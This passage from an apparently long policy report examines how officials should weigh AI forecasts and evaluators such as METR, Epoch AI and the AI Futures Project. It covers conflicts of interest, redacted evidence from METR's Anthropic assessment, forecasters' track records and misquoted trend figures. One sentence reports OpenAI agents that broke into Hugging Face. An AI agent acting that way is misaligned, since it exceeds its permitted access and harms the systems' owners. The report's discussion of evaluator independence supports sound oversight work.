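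A forecaster's funding should matter most when officials can't check the answer themselves. Officials can roughly check Epoch AI's estimate of a model's training compute from the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, regardless of who funded the estimate. They have no similar way to check a forecaster's probability that AI will automate research by 2028.

### Distance from AI companies

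The International AI Safety Report has an explicit rule of marking references by industry authors with an asterisk, so readers can see when a claim about AI comes from people who sell it. The METR and Epoch AI sources in its section on capabilities by 2030 have no asterisk.

The asterisk is useful, but it shows only who wrote a source. A METR study would not have one even if an AI company had supplied free computing power and removed evidence from the study before publication. Joint work, such as the article on compute thresholds by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, is also awkward to label.

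METR has tightened its rules on donations from employees of AI labs. It was once open to these donations as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described that policy in a forum post (elizabethbarnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*) and listed it among the group's conflicting incentives. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it still accepts free access to the labs' models, which Barnes also listed as a conflict.

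Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would bar people from auditing someone they had lived with or dated. He also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

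Gyges was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI companies host evaluators permanently. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal power that the evaluators would lack. They work for a public authority, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.

Anthropic's standard for independence, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does fairly well on the financial part, since it takes no payment from Anthropic for assessments. It can't really meet the operational part, because it can't study unreleased models unless the developer gives it access.

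METR's behaviour is probably better evidence of its credibility than its social ties. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, partly for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Three months later Anthropic gave METR staff far deeper access than before, so this public criticism did not end their work together. A finding that forced Anthropic to delay a product would be a harder test, and METR hasn't yet faced one in public.

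### Open data

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should have to show they are credible by publishing as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could form their own view on the difficult scientific questions. If evaluators published only a verdict, a company could choose a friendly evaluator and nobody would be able to tell.

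Cotra also argues that publishing more evidence would help competing companies as well as regulators. For legal and social reasons, they find it hard to share safety information with each other privately, so they learn about each other's methods mostly from what is public.

METR only partly meets this standard. It published an appendix on the methods it used to investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but did not publish its prompts or code. The prompts presumably told AI models what to look for in the agents' records, and different wording might have produced different counts. Cotra acknowledges the omission, but thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as METR can.

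Epoch AI's database is easier to check, since anyone can download it and fit a different trend. Readers can also see that Epoch AI rates its estimate for GPT-4 as Speculative, and why, but they can't improve on it without information that only OpenAI has.

### Access to hidden evidence

Some questions can be answered only from inside a company, which may then restrict what outsiders learn. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the clearest example, and it matters because the AI Futures Project relied heavily on it for its November forecast.

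The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR still got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

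METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A few redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Several figures in the public version bear on this:

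| Basis | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| The same index, with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1–2.9x |
| The index with every developer's models included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The index combines many benchmarks and is Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI designed. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty moves the estimate more than that uncertainty does, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models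 to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra AI help. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

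An official can examine the arguments about the index but has to take the rest on trust. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. His reason is convenient, but it is also serious, because publishing the details could make the problem worse if AI research is already accelerating dangerously.

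The public learned from METR that Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on its research was close to a factor of two, which Anthropic's own public risk report had not made clear. That report, released in August, described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two and said the figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it was also consistent with a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

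In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Officials who read only the public risk report would have had little reason to suspect this.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the assessment at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. The European Commission can already demand documents from developers under the AI Act. Reading the full version might not settle the matter, because METR's team saw the evidence and was not unanimous, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

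### Track record

Officials can also check how a forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd did this for the previous 18 months of AI forecasts. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

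| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
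| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts because events had moved 70–90% as fast as its scenario. The scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, but its dates were earlier than their median forecasts, so they would have expected reality to run somewhat behind it. Even so, its revenue figure was much too low.

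Todd compared each central forecast with the outcome and, for five formal forecasts made on a Forecasting Research Institute panel, checked whether the result fell within the stated range. Three results did or seemed likely to. The other two forecasts, including the one for FrontierMath, greatly underestimated the pace of progress. Todd attributes the misses partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. It did, but many of the forecasts had assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one.

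The other mistake was to assume that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. Todd thinks early progress fits a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. On such a curve, a forecaster who sees a gain of two percentage points and expects another two will soon predict scores that are too low.

A stricter method would score the probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. The score for that forecast is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. With enough questions, officials could use such scores to compare forecasters fairly, including those who are often right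 but overconfident.

Todd's comparison is too weak to support a precise ranking. Todd chose the questions and was one of the forecasters, and some of the questions were still open. The results are also closely linked, because forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all tend to be too slow when AI improves faster than expected. Six such misses are therefore much weaker evidence than six unrelated ones. The same method would have favoured the sceptics in a period of slow progress.

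The results give officials reason to doubt that reputation is a good way to choose forecasters. Superforecasters, who earned their reputation on geopolitics and have less commercial interest in AI than most experts, did worst. Company leaders' forecasts were close, but these leaders have inside knowledge and an obvious reason to sound confident. Deep knowledge of AI doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

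This record gives officials some reason to favor the specialists when the two groups disagree, as they did in the Safety Report about the chance of a sharp acceleration. It is less useful to a finance ministry, because most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The people who forecast benchmarks most accurately may therefore not be the best ones to ask about jobs.

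## How trend data are misread or relied on too heavily

People who quote AI trend data often misread it in one of five ways. They present a narrow measure as a general one, leave out the success rate or uncertainty interval, use an old version, treat a scenario as a prediction, or treat a company's claim as independent research. Officials who quote a figure correctly can still rely on it too heavily, by basing more of a decision on it than it can support. Either mistake can make AI progress look faster or slower than it is.

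### Narrow results stated as general ones

Liz Kendall said in April 2026 that "AI model capabilities" were doubling every four months, but the evidence was about software and hacking tasks. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, made the much broader claim that machines now surpass people in intelligence for the first time. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) point out in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that he offered no evidence. He also didn't name a test, so nobody can check the claim.

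METR's time-horizon chart is easy to apply too broadly. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review wrote that people often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex. Officials should read it as a measure of software work that can be checked, and not use it to judge tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where it can take a long time to learn whether the choice was good.

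Overgeneralizing can also make AI look less useful than it is. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed their planned tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A blog post, *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), turned this into the headline "Developers Are Still 19% Slower With AI". The headline omits that the programmers were experienced and already knew the code. A beginner, or someone starting a new project, might get a very different result.

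The headline's arithmetic is also slightly wrong. If a task takes 19% longer, a programmer does about 16% less work per hour (1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84).

### Missing intervals and old versions

The word "still" in that headline is a bigger error. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) gave these results:

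| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so on their own they don't show that AI helped. But METR did not find the 19% slowdown again, and it thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025.

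METR also warned that the second trial was unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers found it difficult to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

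Withheld tasks can distort the result a lot. Suppose a developer has four five-hour tasks that AI shortens by 4% and one 20-hour task that it shortens to two hours. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to about 21, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial records a saving of only 4%. METR thinks the problem affected a minority of tasks and developers, so the real bias is probably smaller than in this example, but it still thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on the benefit.

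Other people misread the update in the opposite direction. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. These posts used only the figure for the ten returning developers and left out its confidence interval and METR's warning. Even if that figure were accurate, an 18% cut in time would mean about 22% more work per hour, not 18%.

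*Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the first trial more carefully. The headline gave the result as tasks taking 20% longer "in one experiment", which was fair in January 2026, before METR's update, although the tools tested were already at least six months old. Anyone quoting the trial now should give the dates and mention the second trial.

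The first trial also found that developers overestimated how much AI helped them. This finding may be more useful to officials, because it gives them reason to be wary of surveys in which staff estimate how much time AI saves, however new the tools are.

### A scenario taken for a prediction

In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he was worried about a world in which AI made bank accounts and communications insecure, and that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2025) identifies this paper as *AI 2027*. Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

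This exchange doesn't show that Vance took the scenario as a prediction, since people can worry about something they consider only possible. The critique *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that readers broadly took the scenario as a recommendation and a warning about competition with China, and gives Vance as an example. But Vance raised China when answering a question about pausing that itself mentioned an arms race, and he may well have held that view before reading anything by Kokotajlo.

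Vance's later statements don't settle the matter. In September 2026 he rejected calls to slow AI development and compared AI companies' requests for regulation to a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later he dismissed the idea that AI could seize nuclear weapons but warned that the most powerful models already posed serious cybersecurity risks (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026). His concern about hacking is consistent with the 2025 interview, but it could have come from many other sources.

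It isn't obvious how to classify *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call it their "best guess" and one of many possible futures. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and are not recommending the scenario. Pethokoukis is therefore mistaken to call it less a forecast than a thought experiment. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that fast.

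Much of the confusion is between the most likely year and the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI reaches some milestone before 2027, 20% during 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances for each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of that year is only 30%. The median is in 2029, when the total passes 50%. *AI 2027* was built around the most likely year, and its authors' medians were later.

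In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its forecasts. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in this coverage. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027, and several exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing December 2030 with the old most likely year, 2027, makes the delay look a year longer. The forecasters accept some responsibility for not prominently displaying their old medians or new most likely years.

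Officials reassured by those articles would have had to reconsider within the year. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

### A company's forecast taken for research

In May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that at the time of the last budget negotiations, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

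The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind this claim. After about three months the Commission replied that it had used its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission named four experts: Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All but Bengio run companies that benefit when customers and investors expect rapid progress.

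These executives may know things that outsiders don't, and Todd's comparison found that company leaders' recent forecasts were fairly accurate. But the Commission should have presented their views as companies' forecasts. It also had independent evidence available from the International AI Safety Report, published four months earlier, and METR's time horizons, published in March. Even Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than most researchers, had a median forecast of 2028 for AGI.

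RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that more than 70 AI scientists signed a letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement and seek impartial evidence. The letter soon had more than 200 signatures. A Commission spokesperson answered that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This position is sensible, and von der Leyen did say "approach", which is weaker than "reach", but she gave a specific year without defining what would happen in it.

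Coverage of the protest introduced new errors. In L'Indipendente's Italian version of the quotation, AI reaches human reasoning instead of approaching it. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, says the remark was about superintelligence, which von der Leyen had not mentioned. The article also lists the three executives among her sources but omits Bengio.

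The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission's reply contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT, as reported in RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. Officials may therefore have found some of the sources after the speech, to answer the request, though a single link can't prove it.

The forecast has proved more accurate than its sourcing gave reason to expect. Whether AI has "approached human reasoning" depends on the definition, since it is still weaker at work that needs judgement. Even so, its recent results in mathematics make the older expectation of 2050 look far too late. The scientists were right to object to the sourcing, but their objection didn't show that the date was wrong.

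### Plans that assume too little progress

The 2050 date is an example of a forecast that was too cautious. By von der Leyen's account, officials expected that date when they negotiated a budget that runs until 2027. They allocated 90% of it in advance and left less than 4% for flexible use. She didn't identify any spending that would have been different if they had expected faster progress, but a budget like that is hard to change when a forecast turns out to be wrong.

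Old trend figures cause similar errors. The White House's 2026 economic report and the Safety Report both used METR's seven-month doubling time instead of its newer, faster estimate. The seven-month figure is a six-year average, which makes sense for a forecaster who expects growth to return to its old rate, but neither report explains why growth would do so.

Specialists also make forecasts that are too cautious. Seven weeks after publishing forecasts for the end of 2026, Cotra wrote that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative", because of METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6. That result alone was weak evidence of acceleration, since its wide interval included almost no improvement on the previous best model. METR's November results showed that Cotra was right to revise the forecasts anyway.

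Underestimating AI progress probably attracts less criticism than overestimating it. A leader who says that AI will approach human reasoning next year may be criticized in an open letter, while few people will write to a ministry about an outdated doubling time in an annex. The consequences can be just as serious, because a ministry that expects slow progress may not have staff or safeguards in place when a new capability arrives.

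### Overreliance on correct figures

A simple way to detect overreliance on a figure is to vary it across its plausible range and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to buy AI coding tools and correctly quotes METR's result for the returning developers in the second trial. The plausible range runs from tasks taking 38% less time, which would make the tools an excellent purchase, to tasks taking 9% more time, which would make them a bad one. The result is too uncertain to settle the decision, so the ministry would do better to run a small trial of its own.

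Von der Leyen's budget argument depended very little on the poorly sourced AI forecast she used. She wanted a more flexible budget partly because nobody could predict technology, but also because of natural disasters, war and changing trade rules. Her argument would have been just as good if she had said that AI would approach human reasoning in 2035.

The EU may rely too heavily on training compute. Developers can count it fairly accurately, but a legal presumption of systemic risk depends on whether it exceeds a threshold. Power planners can also rely too heavily on a correctly quoted forecast if they build for a single point in a wide range.

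Officials could also rely too heavily on the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Lifland and colleagues quote METR's estimates for Anthropic accurately, but their figure of 1.7 for AI's own contribution to the speed-up is only a central value. It is roughly the overall speed-up (2) raised to the power of AI's share of it (0.8). The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's plausible range and 2.4 at the top. When the forecasters kept only the model runs that matched 1.7, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

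Lifland and colleagues also used simpler methods, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extrapolates Anthropic's chart of how far the company has automated its research. Another uses people's reports of how much AI speeds them up, which the forecasters admit may be too optimistic. The results justify preparing for 2027 as a serious possibility, but not a plan that works only if the milestone arrives in a particular month.

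None of the cases in this section shows a decision that changed because of a wrong figure. Shrishak and Birhane come closest to claiming one when they argue that the Commission built speculation into its AI Continent plan, in which it predicts that the next frontier models will bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also criticize the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan's wording shows that the Commission believed in rapid progress, but not that it would have chosen a smaller target without that belief. Von der Leyen's speech could not have caused the plan, because the Commission had published it a month earlier.

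Some of the other costs that Shrishak and Birhane list are even less related to forecasts. For example, the Commission expects its text-generating AI project to cost about €7 million over three years. Its value for money depends on what the Commission's staff can do with existing models, not on when AI might match human reasoning.

### Checks for each error

| Case | Check | What it would have revealed |
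|---|---|---|
| Kendall's April speech | Ask what is doubling, and on which tasks | The length of software or hacking tasks, not AI capabilities in general |
| The "18% boost" | Find the interval and the results for other groups | A range from 38% less time to 9% more, and only 4% less for new developers |
| "Still 19% slower" | Open the newest publication from the same group | METR no longer found a slowdown and thought AI was probably helping more |
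| Coverage of *AI 2027* | Compare medians with medians | Kokotajlo's AGI date had moved by about two and a half years |
| Von der Leyen's speech | Ask who made the forecast and what they sell | Three of the four named experts ran AI or chip companies |
| Seven-month projections in 2026 | Repeat the calculation with the latest growth rate | Month-long tasks about two years earlier |
| Ministry buying coding tools | Repeat the decision at both ends of the interval | The purchase is excellent at one end and wasteful at the other |

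Most of these checks take a few minutes when a document names its source. In von der Leyen's case, the ICCL needed a formal request and about three months because the speech didn't name one. Speechwriters could prevent such delays by keeping a public note of the source, date and exact measure behind every figure.
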